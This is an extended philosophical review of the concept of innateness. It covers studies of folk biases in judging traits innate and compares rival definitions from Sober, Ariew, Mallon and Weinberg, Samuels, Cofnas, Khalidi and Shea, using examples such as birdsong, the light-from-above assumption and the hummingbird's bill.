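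Participants in the third and fourth experiments were asked outright whether the same traits were inborn. They said yes 63 per cent of the time for non-cognitive adult traits and 30 per cent for cognitive ones. For infant traits, the figures were 66 and 36 per cent.

In the fifth experiment, 20 people read descriptions of published infant studies and predicted whether newborns would pass. Only 25 per cent thought that newborns could match a number of sounds to a number of dots, while 85 per cent thought that newborns would prefer happy faces to angry ones. But researchers had found the number matching in newborns, whereas the study of faces tested seven-month-old babies.

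Berent and her colleagues designed the last three experiments to separate bias from ignorance. They told participants that all the traits were innate, or that researchers thought they were, and then asked whether the traits would emerge in individuals raised without exposure to them.

| Subject | Participants | Cognitive trait | Motor trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 40 | 5.74 | 6.13 |
| Aliens | 20 | 5.10 | 6.03 |
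| Human language | 40 | 4.90 | 5.85 |

People mostly accepted what they had read (every average was above the midpoint of 4), but less readily for cognitive traits.

The weak point of most of these experiments is that participants judged whether a trait would appear without any exposure to it, which is a demanding test for something like language. A person could believe that children have an innate capacity for grammar and still doubt that it would appear in children who had never heard anyone speak. The third and fourth experiments avoided this problem by having participants judge whether traits are inborn. The results showed the same pattern, so the measure can't fully explain it.

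In *Is Empiricism Innate?*, a larger study with similar results, Wang and Feigenson (2019) asked 1,188 people about basic abilities to perceive and think, some of which researchers have documented in the first days of life. Participants attributed these abilities more to learning and instruction than to genes or innateness. They also thought the abilities appear later in life than they do. This was true of American adults, adults from a culture that believes in reincarnation, children, and professional scientists, including psychologists and neuroscientists.

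Berent explains the pattern by two conflicting intuitions. People tend to think that the mind is immaterial, and that what a living thing inherits is something material inside it. Knowledge therefore seems unlikely to be inherited, while emotions should seem more likely to be, because people feel them in the body and see them in the face.

Berent, Barrett and Platt (2020), in *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, tested this second prediction with 20 emotions, including anger and boredom. To measure innateness, they asked 60 people how likely hunter-gatherers with no Western contacts would be to match facial expressions to stories as Americans do. The same people rated how clearly each emotion shows in the face and in the body. Across emotions, the innateness measure correlated at 0.94 with the face ratings and at 0.81 with the body ratings.

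The figure of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the two questions overlap. An emotion has to show in the face before anyone can recognise it there. Being recognised everywhere is also closer to universality than to innateness, since a learned expression could be universal.

The second experiment is better evidence because it changed what people believed about the body. One group of 60 read that each emotion has its own location in the brain, and another 60 read that scientists had found no such locations. Their average ratings were 4.77 and 4.27, respectively. In the third experiment, 60 people read that a scientist believed people learn these emotions from their own culture. They still rated six "basic" emotions, such as fear and disgust, at 4.67, though their ratings of the other emotions fell to 3.85. Berent and colleagues call the bias "modest and relative". They add that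 the reasoning is mistaken, since learned skills also have locations in the brain, but that basic emotions may still be innate.

### Perhaps the contrast is with animals

The psychologist Daniel Nettle has a different explanation for the cognitive traits. His paper *Innateness is for animals* reports five preregistered studies with 1,008 British adults, which tested whether people associate innateness with animals and withhold it from whatever seems distinctively human.

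In his first study, 200 people imagined noticing, for example, that an individual was good at finding wild fruit or hid at sudden noises. The odds that they would call the behaviour innate were about five times as high for an animal as for a person, and the odds that they would call it typical of others of the same kind were about eight times as high.

Nettle also repeated Berent's first experiment with 30 of her traits. Like Berent, he found that people rated traits that involve thinking as less innate. But whether a trait seemed to occur in animals predicted the innateness ratings better, and once he took that into account, thinking made no significant difference. The two predictors were so closely correlated (r = −0.83) that their effects are hard to separate with only 30 traits, so Berent's explanation is still possible.

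Some of Nettle's results were not what he expected. In his fifth study, people rated thoughtful abilities as less innate in animals than in humans. He attributes this to having chosen abilities that are unusual in animals. He also failed to replicate a later finding by Berent that people with an autism diagnosis rate human knowledge as more innate than other people do.

Nettle's second study matters most here because it reversed the usual question. He told people about an alien creature with a certain behaviour. Some read that the behaviour was innate and in its genes, others that the creature had acquired it through experience. Those who read "innate" rated the behaviour as far more fixed, by roughly two standard deviations, and as more typical of the creature's kind, by a little over one. The result for fixity comes close to restating what participants had read, since a behaviour that comes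 from experience obviously depends on experience. But they had to infer typicality, because he had told them nothing about other members of the species, and some individuals can have an unlearned trait that the rest of their species lacks, as people with PKU do.

### Does a folk bias count against the concept?

Griffiths and colleagues think their experiments strengthen the case against using "innate" in science. Samuels explains their argument by comparing "innate" with "tonk", a logical connective that the philosopher Arthur Prior invented as a joke. One rule for tonk lets people infer "A tonk B" from "A", and another lets them infer "B" from "A tonk B", so together the rules let them derive any statement from any other. "Innate" would be a milder case. People infer "innate" from "typical" and then "fixed" from "innate", so they conclude that a trait is fixed when they only have evidence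 that it is common.

This requires both steps, and Samuels pointed out in 2016 that the birdsong experiments had tested only the first. Applying a word based on several separate signs is harmless by itself. Geologists do it with "mineral", checking whether a substance occurs naturally and is stable at room temperature, among other things. Samuels also objected that a fault in the everyday concept need not carry over to science, where words like "heat" and "weight" have their own meanings.

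Other evidence weakens both objections. Nettle's alien study supplies the missing step, at least from "innate" to "typical" and at least for laypeople. Samuels acknowledges that his own work with Knobe suggests researchers don't have a separate concept. But nobody has yet told scientists that a trait is innate and recorded what else they conclude about it, or followed both steps in the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Linquist and his colleagues collected published examples of researchers sliding from one property to another, including some researchers who had acknowledged that the word is ambiguous. These examples don't show that it happens often.

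The defenders' best reply is that scientists can correct their first impressions. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, argues that even if "innate" began as a folk notion, its critics have not shown that cognitive scientists can't rehabilitate it. Some philosophers already describe the scientific dispute in narrower terms. For Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, calling a body of knowledge innate means claiming that it is there from the start or develops without external input, not that everyone has it or that it serves a purpose. Samuels adds that filtering out first impressions may be how researchers use a flawed concept well. He and Knobe knew of no psychological hypothesis on which a trait is both innate and learned, so published work seems to avoid at least that confusion.

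In the experiments, people corrected themselves when they saw two cases side by side with the relevant words underlined, but participants who saw only one story, including scientists, did not. A researcher studying one trait in one species is usually in the same position as the participants who saw one story. Careful writing and peer review may supply the missing contrast, though no one has tested that.

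The evidence of bias doesn't favour either side in disputes about whether particular traits are innate. Griffiths worries that people move too easily from "common" to "innate", while Berent's results suggest that they are too slow to accept that knowledge can be innate. A critic of innate grammar could cite the first bias and a defender could cite the second, but neither bias shows how children acquire grammar.

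The experiments give scientists a practical reason to be more specific. Participants set aside their first impressions once they knew which difference was at issue, such as whether the bird had learned to navigate. A researcher who knows that a trait isn't learned can write "not learned" instead of "innate", which gives readers less reason to suppose that the trait is also universal.

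## Can one of the properties be what "innate" really means?

Scientists could write "not learned" or "species-typical" instead of "innate", but many still use "innate". In *Innateness as genetic adaptation*, Cofnas (2017) counted 322 uses of the word and its derivatives in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* between 2010 and 2014. They appeared in 26 of the 29 issues, nearly always without any sign that the author found the word troublesome. Several philosophers think that such authors do mean something definite, and each has proposed one innateness-related property, or a refined version of one, as the definition.

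Because these definitions are meant for scientific use, Mallon and Weinberg test them against cases on which both sides of the scientific dispute agree, rather than against everyday intuitions. Nativists hold that much of the mind is innate, and empiricists trace most of it to experience, but both regard having ten fingers as innate and the belief that water is wet as acquired. A definition that gets these cases wrong can't capture what the two sides are arguing about.

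The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought in 2001 that nobody had a way to define "innate" except as "not learned", or "learned" except as "not innate", and he doubted that anyone could do better. A useful definition has to avoid this circularity.

### Invariance and canalization

In 1975 the philosopher Stephen Stich considered defining an innate trait as one that an organism will show in the normal course of development. Under Elliott Sober's 1998 version, a trait is innate for a genotype if and only if it emerges in every environment in a given range. In reaction-norm notation, a trait value P is innate for genotype G over a range R if f_G(E) = P for every environment E in R. Sober did not specify R and suspected that researchers would have to choose it to suit their purposes.

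This definition would work equally well for fingers, birdsong and grammar. It also explains why researchers rear animals in isolation to test whether a trait still develops when the environment changes.

Stich himself supplied a counterexample, the belief that water quenches thirst, which nearly everyone acquires in any normal environment. Ariew's counterexample is the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, which people typically pick up from food and water. Samuels points out that the definition also misclassifies scientists. It would make Jean Piaget a nativist because he thought that children's understanding develops through a highly invariant series of stages, but his theory is a standard example of the opposite view.

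These cases show that a trait can be invariant without being innate. Khalidi argues in *Innate Cognitive Capacities* that a trait can also be innate without being invariant. Exceptional aptitude at chess might be largely innate, yet it appears only in people who come across the game and train at it. Counting only normal environments doesn't help, because researchers often get their best evidence from abnormal ones. Rats reared in the dark still develop depth perception, and birds of some species sing normally even after experimenters deafen them.

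Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, gives two reasons for replacing flat reaction norms with canalization. A reaction norm is an average over all the individuals with a genotype, whereas innateness is supposed to concern how one individual develops. The usual graph also covers only environments that stay constant throughout development. An insect might grow to the same size at a steady 15 °C as at a steady 25 °C, but be stunted by swings between the two. Ariew defines a trait as innate to the degree that it is canalized in Waddington's sense, which also covers such swings.

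He illustrates this with an experiment by Waddington, who exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour. Some of them developed a second thorax. Waddington bred from these flies, and after about twenty generations some of their descendants grew the second thorax without any ether. This is probably the best argument for the canalization account, because it shows how selection can turn a reaction to an unusual environment into an innate trait, and it does not assume that genes act alone.

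Ariew replies that universal beliefs are invariant only because they depend on a condition that never varies. Mallon and Weinberg accept this explanation but object that his definition leaves it out. The belief about water is also insensitive to a wide range of conditions, including climate, diet and language, so it too seems to be highly canalized. Ariew could exclude this belief by adopting the stricter meaning of "canalized", which requires an evolved mechanism to protect the trait's development. But if Sterelny is right that people's skill at classifying living things is both canalized and culturally learned, the stricter definition would make that skill innate.

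Canalization may also explain less than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linquist argues that Waddington's landscape is only a vivid description of invariance. Molecular biologists treat canalization as something they still have to explain, perhaps by redundant genes or by feedback between them. Canalization is also hard to establish in practice, because the influences on a trait can be hard to guess. For example, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects how well they perform sexually as adults. Before anyone studied licking, a careful researcher could have concluded that male rats' sexual behaviour was well buffered.

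### Closed processes

Mallon and Weinberg keep invariance but add a condition about how the trait develops. On their account, a trait is innate in an organism to the extent that

1. the organism would develop it across the range of normal environments, and
2. the immediate cause of its development is a closed process.

A process is closed if it can produce only a few different results, however the environment varies, and open if it can produce many. The process that lays out the human body is closed. An embryo may fail to grow arms or kidneys in a harsh enough environment, but it almost never grows them in unusual places. Learning is very open, since it can lead a person to believe almost anything. The belief about water is therefore not innate, even though everybody has it. Eating is also open, because people can swallow many different things, so the gut bacterium is not innate either.

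Sex in turtles shows why both conditions are necessary. The process that makes a turtle male or female has few possible results, so it may well be closed. But the result varies with the temperature of the egg, so a turtle's sex fails the invariance condition. Human sex normally depends on chromosomes and meets both conditions.

The definition depends on how one divides development into processes. Someone could describe "the process that produces the belief that water is wet and nothing else", and that process would be perfectly closed. Describing the development of every trait this way would make every trait innate. One could also treat everything that happened to Noam Chomsky as he grew up as a single process and conclude that none of his traits are innate. Even without such contrived divisions, the development of fingers depends on the mother's eating, which is an open process.

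Mallon and Weinberg reply that processes are real, and that scientists identify them by their evolved function or physical mechanism, not by the trait they produce. Only the immediate cause has to be closed, so it doesn't matter that a fetus needs food. They admit that if biology turns out to have no use for real, distinct processes, innateness will prove disreputable too. The definition therefore depends on how biologists eventually classify developmental processes. They defended the account again in *Living with innateness (and environmental dependence too)* (2008), after Griffiths and Machery had called for scientists to give up the concept of innateness.

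Mallon and Weinberg's new definition may sometimes conflict with one of their reasons for rejecting simple invariance, which was that nativists and empiricists agree that whatever comes from learning is not innate. They say that if a process existed whose only product was the belief that water is wet, they would call that belief innate after all. A highly specialised form of learning could be such a process, and the belief would then be both learned and innate.

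### Psychological primitiveness

In 2002 Samuels proposed a definition of innateness for cognitive science alone. He defined innate psychological structures as primitive ones. A structure is primitive if, according to some correct psychological theory, people have it, but no such theory explains how an individual acquires it. Samuels means the theories of a completed psychology, so a structure isn't innate just because psychologists haven't yet worked out where it comes from. Biology may still explain how people acquire a primitive structure, and Samuels expects that it often will.

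The philosopher Fiona Cowie had already found this idea in Fodor's work. On her reading, calling a trait innate expresses "metatheoretical gloom" about the chances of explaining psychologically how it is acquired. The definition explains why psychologists contrast "innate" with "learned", since learning is a psychological explanation. It also excludes the belief about water and classifies Piaget correctly. It doesn't cover gut bacteria or fingers, because Samuels gives up on a single definition for both biology and psychology.

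The best-known counterexample is Fodor's imaginary Latin pill. Someone swallows the pill, it rearranges the chemistry of their brain, and they know Latin. No psychological theory explains how they acquired it, so their knowledge of Latin is psychologically primitive, but nobody would call it innate. Samuels also mentions real cases, such as memory loss after brain damage and the hallucinations caused by Ross River fever. Khalidi adds strokes that take away people's language, and brain surgery that has left patients with a condition like sociopathy.

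Samuels replies by adding that a structure is innate only if the person would acquire it in the normal course of events, which doesn't include taking a Latin pill or having a stroke.

This works for the pill, but Mallon and Weinberg think it relies on invariance, which Samuels had rejected. Latin pills were never a problem for invariance theorists, because very few environments contain them. Samuels also leaves "normal" largely unexplained. Khalidi illustrates this problem with adolescent depression, which can arise in arguably normal circumstances, has a partly chemical explanation, and isn't generally thought innate. But Khalidi grants that most explanations of depression mix chemistry with psychology, which weakens the example. If psychology supplies part of the explanation, it's unclear that the depression was primitive.

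Khalidi's other objection is more damaging. Nativists often say that experience "triggers" an innate structure, and psychologists want to know which experiences do so and how much exposure a child needs. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who criticize nativism about language, even describe two kinds of language learning, one that draws on inborn linguistic information and one that relies on general methods. If psychologists can explain how a child's inborn grammar becomes active, that grammar is not primitive, and the most famous example of an innate structure does not fit the definition.

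Mallon and Weinberg also find it odd to define a feature of the mind by what a science can explain, since physicists don't define mass or charge that way. As a repair, they suggest defining an innate structure as one that no psychological *process* produces. This definition requires a way to tell which processes are psychological. University departments are no guide, because cognitive neuroscience straddles the boundary between psychology and other fields, and that boundary moves. Some cognitive scientists hold that psychological processes are those that manipulate symbols, but other researchers explain parts of the mind without symbols. The distinction between "psychological" and "non-psychological" is therefore nearly as hard to define as the one between "innate" and "learned".

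### Information in the genome

Lorenz answered Lehrman at length in 1965. Browne explains that Lorenz could not easily give up innateness, because his whole evolutionary understanding of behaviour depended on it. He accepted that every trait comes from genes and environment together. But he thought that behaviour often fits its surroundings so well that the animal must have information about them. He held that this information could come only from the individual's own experience or from the history of its species, which natural selection has stored in the genome. On this view, innate traits are adapted because of information from the genome.

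Newly hatched chicks peck at grain. Lehrman had cited work by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo suggesting that this pecking grows out of movements in the egg, where the beating heart pushes the embryo's head up and down and fluid enters its throat. If Kuo was right, pecking needs a particular experience to develop. But a chick can't learn from its heartbeat that grain is food, so on Lorenz's definition, pecking at grain can be innate even if Kuo was right.

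Lorenz could therefore also defend the deprivation experiment. He agreed with Lehrman that it shows only which experiences an animal can do without, but held that a researcher can choose to withhold the experiences from which the animal could have learned what the behaviour is good for. Removing the chick's mother before hatching wouldn't test this, because the chick can't learn what is edible from her mere presence. But if the chick has had no contact with food and still eats grain correctly, the information must have come from somewhere else.

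Cofnas points out that Lorenz overlooked culture. Traditions also build up useful information over many generations, so information that doesn't come from individual experience need not come from the genome. Cofnas counts all three as sources of information, and calls a trait innate only if it is a genetic adaptation. He borrows Shea's theory of inherited representation to explain how genes can carry information about the world.

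Cofnas tests the revision on children's habit of copying pointless actions. If selection favoured genes for copying everything a skilled adult does, the habit is innate, even though it only appears in children who grow up around other people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks training produces it. Mothers and infants imitate each other about once a minute when face to face, and mothers start 79 per cent of these exchanges. If she is right, the habit isn't innate. Either way, the habit reflects the fact that odd-looking steps often matter. His definition depends only on where that information is stored.

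PKU, a genetic disease, is an obvious problem for defining "innate" as "genetic adaptation", since selection never favoured it. Cofnas denies that scientists call genetic diseases innate. He searched the *Journal of Medical Genetics* and found 44 relevant articles that used the word. Of these, 33 used it about the immune system, and only one article came close to calling a genetic disease innate. The search shows that geneticists rarely call diseases innate, but it isn't good evidence that they use the word to mean "genetic adaptation". "Innate immunity" is a fixed technical phrase, and almost half of the other 11 articles used "innate" for genetic differences between people.

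Useful traits that selection never favoured for their present use are a bigger problem for Cofnas's definition. A young mammal's unfused skull bones help it through the birth canal, but young birds, which hatch from eggs, have unfused skulls too. Cofnas concludes that the genes for unfused skulls probably carry no information about birth. Chomsky has similarly suggested that the key structures of language did not evolve for language. If so, Cofnas's definition seems to imply that universal grammar, the inborn knowledge of language that Chomsky made famous, isn't innate as knowledge of language. Cofnas replies that many linguists still find Chomsky's arguments useful for identifying possible genetic adaptations. That may be true, but nativists and empiricists disagree about whether children have to learn grammar from what they hear, and they could settle that without knowing why grammar evolved.

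The genome may not be the only inherited source of information either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some reptiles build nests of rotting vegetation, which keep the eggs at temperatures that produce a suitable mix of males and females. Selection shaped the nests for this purpose, so on the same theory the warmth of the nest carries information. Cofnas could reply, as he does about beavers and their dams, that the information about how to build is in the parents' genes. That seems right for nests, but the hatchling's sex then depends on information that was never in its own genome.

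### Triggering

Khalidi also defines innateness in terms of information, but he compares the information an organism receives with the capacity it comes to show. On his definition, a cognitive capacity is innate for an organism if the organism would come to show it in conditions that contain less information than the capacity itself. The conditions then trigger the capacity, and the organism does not learn it from them. He traces the idea to Plato's *Meno*, in which an uneducated slave boy answers Socrates' questions and arrives at a truth of geometry that no one has told him.

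The word "would" is important. Khalidi compares innateness to fragility. A glass is fragile if it would break when someone struck it lightly, whether or not anyone ever does. His definition has three possible outcomes:

- If the organism shows the capacity in poor conditions, the capacity is innate.
- If it doesn't show the capacity at all, the capacity is not innate.
- If it shows the capacity in rich conditions, the question stays open, although tests on other members of the species may answer it.

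The organism must have whatever it needs to function properly, such as food and an undamaged brain. Khalidi requires nothing else of "normal" circumstances.

The belief about water is not innate on this definition, because daily life contains all the information in it. Chess aptitude can be innate, however rare the conditions in which it appears. The definition also fits linguists' argument from the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that children know more about grammar than they could have worked out from what they hear. In "I'll take this red ball and you take that one", the word "one" could stand for "ball" or for "red ball". Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues argued in 2003 that the sentences from which an infant could learn the grammar of "one" make up only 0.2 per cent of the relevant speech, too few to learn from. Other researchers dispute this conclusion, but the dispute is over whether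 children hear enough to learn the grammar, which is the kind of question that decides innateness on Khalidi's definition.

Khalidi can handle the Latin pill without Samuels's condition. If a scientist rewires someone's brain, or a food leaves them with a new skill, the rewiring or the food must contain the information, so the input was not poor. If the food contained no such information, he is prepared to call the skill innate.

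The weak point of this reply is that he has no independent way to measure the information in a pill. He doesn't think anyone can usefully quantify it. Measures based on causes are too crude, because many things that affect a capacity give the organism no information about it, so he relies on researchers' judgment about which conditions are poor in information. That is reasonable for birdsong, where a bird raised in silence plainly hears less song than one raised with a tutor. But the only reason to think the pill contains information about Latin is that people who take it end up knowing Latin. A nativist could use the same reasoning to claim that genes contain the information, and an empiricist could use it to claim that almost any experience does.

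Poor conditions can't always be ranked, either. One species of bird might sing after deafening but not after isolation, and another might do the reverse. Khalidi accepts this, and would call a song innate relative to deafening or innate relative to isolation. This is sensible, but "innate relative to deafening" means little more than "develops in deafened birds".

### One trait under every definition

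The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the people who proposed these definitions rarely cite one another, and it raises the question of whether their definitions would classify the same traits as innate. One way to find out is to hold the facts about a trait fixed and apply each definition in turn. The visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a good trait to test. The table lists four ways everyone might come to have it.

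| How the assumption arises | Invariance | Closed process | Primitiveness | Genetic adaptation | Triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children learn it by seeing many things lit from above | Innate | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| It develops in any lighting, because selection favoured it | Innate | Innate | Innate | Innate | Innate |
| It develops in any lighting, as a by-product that selection never favoured | Innate | Innate | Innate | Not | Innate |
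| Selection favoured it, but a child must first glimpse some shaded objects, lit from any direction | Innate | Innate | Disputed | Innate | Innate |

The definitions agree only in the second row. In the top row, simple invariance treats the assumption like the belief about water, because all children see things lit from above. In the bottom row, the glimpse adds no information about where light usually comes from, so it only triggers the assumption. Khalidi would expect psychologists to explain how the trigger works, which would mean the assumption is not primitive. Samuels could reply that the triggering involves no psychological process.

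Colombo reviews an experiment on this trait in which Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below. The chickens still behaved as though light came from above. This is the kind of deprivation experiment that Lorenz wanted, because the cage withheld the relevant information and supplied misleading information instead. The result rules out the top row for chickens but can't distinguish between the other three. The assumption was probably not a by-product, though, because it is useful and true of sunlight everywhere.

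In a study of children aged 4 to 12, Rhiannon Thomas and colleagues found that the younger ones relied more on the assumption that shapes bulge outwards, and that the assumption that light comes from above gained weight only later. One explanation is that light has no constant direction relative to a baby's body until the baby can walk. Colombo concludes that people probably acquire the assumption about light through general-purpose learning. That may well be right, but traits can appear late without being learned, as puberty shows. We can't yet tell whether the assumption is innate by Khalidi's definition, because ordinary childhoods contain a great deal of overhead light and nobody has raised children in light from below.

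Better experiments could show which row describes human beings, but no experiment could show which column is correct. Two researchers who agreed that the assumption was an unlearned by-product could still disagree, purely about the word, over whether to call it innate.

### What learning starts from

Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, try to restate the dispute so that it no longer depends on the word "innate". They think that even its participants have widely misunderstood it. In their view, it is about the "acquisition base", the set of psychological structures from which people, together with experience, acquire all their other psychological traits. No psychological process produces the base itself.

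Both sides agree that such a base exists. Empiricists think it is sparse, consisting of some basic sensory and motor representations, perhaps a few biases of attention, and learning mechanisms that work on any subject. Rationalists, as Laurence and Margolis call nativists, think it is rich and includes abstract representations and learning mechanisms that each serve one subject. In a review of their book *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Visser (2026) gives the example of a mechanism specifically for learning about space. A child who used it would learn their spatial concepts, so the concepts would not be innate, but the explanation of where they came from would still be rationalist.

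This is a real improvement because it removes the assumption that showing a concept to be learned counts as a win for empiricism. It also leaves out universality and adaptation, two sources of confusion, since a structure in one person's base need not be universal or an adaptation. Visser raises the worry that it makes rationalism too easy, since a rationalist need not believe in any innate representations. But the claim that newborns have a mechanism that can learn only about space is substantial, and empiricists deny it.

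The restatement still relies on a definition, however. A structure belongs to the base if no psychological process produced it. This is psychological primitiveness, in nearly the form Mallon and Weinberg suggested when they repaired Samuels's definition, so Laurence and Margolis have adopted one sense of "innate" and given it a clearer name. Taken literally, their criterion would put the pill-taker's Latin in the base, so they need something like Samuels's appeal to normal development. They also need a boundary between psychological processes and others. The boundary matters less to them than it did to Samuels, because they are comparing a rich base with a sparse one, and a few doubtful items would not change whether the base is rich or sparse.

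The old ambiguity could still return in how they use evidence. They give seven kinds of argument for a rich base, citing, among other things, abilities that appear early in infancy, similar abilities in other animals, and findings from different cultures. Each is evidence about some other innateness-related property, such as early appearance or universality, and supports a rich base only if shared experience can't explain the finding equally well. For example, infants everywhere see solid objects fall. By two and a half months they have some grasp that objects are solid and continuous, but they understand gravity and inertia only at about six months. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke infers that the earlier knowledge owes more to what infants are born with. Her inference depends on infants getting about equal evidence of solidity and gravity, and so would any use of her finding as evidence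 of what is in the base.

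## Do the properties go together often enough to justify one word?

A psychologist who argues that infants can't have learned something because they know it so early is inferring one property from another. Most inferences between the properties associated with innateness have at least one good counterexample, but an inference can be useful even if it sometimes fails. If "it is an adaptation, so nobody learns it" failed one time in fifty, biologists could remember the exceptions and keep the word "innate".

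### Clusters and clutters

Doctors routinely rely on imperfect correlations between symptoms. People with influenza tend to have a fever, a cough and aching muscles. Some never get the fever, and many people cough for other reasons. But one virus causes all these symptoms, so they occur together more often than they would by chance, and a doctor who has found two of them can reasonably expect the third.

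The critics' favourite comparison for innateness is jade, as Khalidi recounts in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind* (2015). The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have similar colours and hardness by coincidence but different chemical compositions. A chemist who analysed one piece of jade could easily be wrong to assume that the next had the same composition.

Matteo Mameli asked in 2008 which of these patterns innateness follows. A blogger's summary, *Mameli, Matteo* (2009), describes the two hypotheses in his paper. On the cluster hypothesis, properties such as canalization tend to occur together because a deeper causal process produces them, although a trait may have only one of them. On the clutter hypothesis, "innate" mixes up several useful concepts that scientists have only recently begun to separate, and they should probably give up the combined one. Mameli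 treats the choice as an empirical question and expects defenders of the cluster hypothesis to identify the causal process. This is reasonable, because jade's properties also go together even though the name covers two different minerals.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

Mameli and Bateson had already described the statistical half of the test in 2006. Researchers would take a large number of traits, count how many of the eight surviving properties each one has, and plot how many traits get each score. If the properties cluster, most traits should have nearly all of them or hardly any, and the curve should have two peaks. Mameli and Bateson say a flat curve would mean that the properties don't cluster.

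The second half of that rule needs correcting. Suppose the eight properties were independent and each occurred in half of all traits, like eight coin tosses. Out of 200 traits, about 55 would have exactly four properties, and on average fewer than one would have all eight. The curve would have a single hump in the middle. A flat curve, with about 22 traits at every score from zero to eight, would moderately support the cluster hypothesis, because it would mean that the properties go together to some extent, with an average correlation of about 0.33 between any two.

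Mameli and Bateson scored only nine traits. If we count only the definite yeses in their table, grooming in rats has all eight properties, normal human limbs have seven and an infant's smile has six. The osprey's fishing, the queen bee's reproductive behaviour and femaleness in turtles have four each. The genetic disorder PKU and the belief that water is a liquid have three each, and the belief that the Earth is round has none. These scores don't form two peaks, but Mameli and Bateson used the table to show that a trait can have some of the properties without the others, so it is weak evidence about traits in general.

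Nobody seems to have measured the correlations between these properties across a large sample of traits. Mameli and Bateson wrote in 2006 that researchers had not investigated the question thoroughly because they had assumed the answer. The philosophers who have since defended or attacked the cluster hypothesis argue from evolutionary theory and from studies of single traits.

Counting how often the properties go together would be difficult. Traits don't come in ready-made units, so one biologist might count a bird's song as one trait and another as a dozen. A bee's caste also has a different set of the properties from the rule that determines it. Biologists have mostly studied traits that interested them, which are often striking adaptations. Mameli and Bateson add that the properties may cluster in some domains and not others, perhaps in insect behaviour but not in human cognition. Shea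 has an argument for why that might be so.

### The hummingbird's bill

The purple-throated carib is a hummingbird that feeds on the flowers of heliconia plants. Males grow bills that fit the short, straight flowers of one species. Females are smaller, but they grow longer, curved bills that fit the long, curved flowers of another. A young bird's bill doesn't get its shape from contact with the flowers, so Shea asks where the information about the flowers' shape came from.

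He answers that selection supplied it. A genetic variant made a longer, more curved bill more likely. The birds that carried it fed better and left more offspring, so it spread. Variants that produced a worse match became rarer, and the bills came to match the flowers without any of the birds having to detect a flower's shape while their bills were growing. Today, someone could make a good guess at the shape of the flowers a female feeds on by examining her bill.

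Shea goes further and says that genes represent this information, as sentences do. A sentence can be false, unlike smoke, which carries information about fire only in the sense that the two go together. He thinks genes can be false too, because the whole system of DNA evolved to pass traits down the generations, and an organism's development responds to genes somewhat as worker bees respond to a returning bee's dance showing where to find nectar. Suppose selection favoured a gene because it suited a warm climate, and the climate then turned cold. On his account, the gene still represents the climate as warm, and the animal still grows a body suited to warmth. Shea argues in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* that individual development can in this way use information that selection built up over many generations.

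Mameli and Bateson object that this notion of genetic information is hard to apply to genetic disorders and new mutations, which selection has not favoured for anything. This is a problem for a general theory of genetic information, but it matters less here because the rest of Shea's argument could rely on the history of selection alone.

That history links several properties. The variant spread because its effect was useful, so the bill is an adaptation. A variant that keeps spreading eventually becomes typical of the species. A bird can grow the right bill without learning anything about flowers. Selection could not have favoured the variant unless it produced the bill fairly reliably in the conditions of the time, so it should still do so wherever present conditions fall within the same range. Continued selection may also have added canalization. None of this requires the trait to develop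 independently of the environment.

The argument also assumes that, in a species with little or no culture, useful information comes mainly from the individual's own experience and its genes. If such an animal's body or behaviour suits its surroundings in a way that does not depend on learning, selection on genes is very probably the reason. Adaptation, invariance and independence from learning should therefore occur together more often than by chance.

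Shea doesn't claim more than that. In *Genetic Representation Explains the Cluster of Innateness-Related Properties* (2012), he accepts that the inferences are logically invalid and lead to false conclusions in many actual cases. The modest claim is convincing for hummingbirds and most other animals. But the argument shows only that the association is positive, and a very weak association could still be "better than chance".

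Behaviour should follow the same pattern as bills, though one famous example is in doubt. Lorenz argued that male sticklebacks must have innate information that rivals have red bellies, because these fish attack objects with red undersides even if they have never met another male. Mameli and Bateson note that nobody has replicated the well-known experiment he used.

There may also be other common causes. Livnat attributes both innateness and stereotyped behaviour to a process in which mutation tends to simplify what is already in the genome while selection keeps it working. His explanation assumes, unorthodoxly, that the mutations behind adaptive evolution are not accidental. Shea's explanation is safer because it requires only ordinary natural selection.

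### What culture does to the links

People have a third source of useful information. They can take it from their culture without anybody having worked it out.

Shea's main example is overimitation, the habit of copying pointless steps. In the experiment with the transparent box, children copied such steps but chimpanzees did not. When the box was opaque, both copied every step, which made sense because they couldn't see which steps mattered. Other experiments show that children know the extra steps are unnecessary.

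Children's habit of copying even steps that seem pointless can preserve practices whose benefits nobody can see. Suppose that some families soak a root overnight before cooking it, and that soaking slightly lowers the risk of illness. People fall ill for so many reasons that no one notices the difference. But if children copy their parents faithfully, the families that soak the root will on average raise slightly more children, who will soak it too. After many generations, nearly everyone may be doing it. Selection has then stored information about the root in people's habits, much as it stored information about flowers in the hummingbird's genes. A clever child who skipped the soaking because it seemed pointless would have lost that information. Shea's term "inherited representation" covers adaptive information whether genes or culture pass it on.

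Soaking the root would be an adaptation, and it could be universal. It might also be invariant across many kinds of childhood, or even canalized if other customs protected it. Yet every child would have to learn it. So it would be wrong to infer that people don't learn it just because it is an adaptation, and it might be equally wrong to expect it to vary easily from place to place just because they do.

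Whether children have enough evidence to learn such a practice depends on whether they are supposed to learn just the steps or also why the steps matter. They see every step, but they may never see anything that shows why the steps matter. Shea seems to give both answers, saying in one passage that a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would apply to culturally selected traits, and in another that it would fail because the information comes from social stimuli.

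Human flexibility weakens the link between adaptation and invariance. Shea borrows the biologist Eva Jablonka's comparison of recent human cognition to a hand rather than a Swiss army knife. The hand is a complex adaptation, but it can be used for an open-ended range of tasks. If selection gave people a general ability to adjust to the surroundings they grow up in, their skills and customs could be well adapted and still differ greatly between societies. People in all societies would share little more than that ability.

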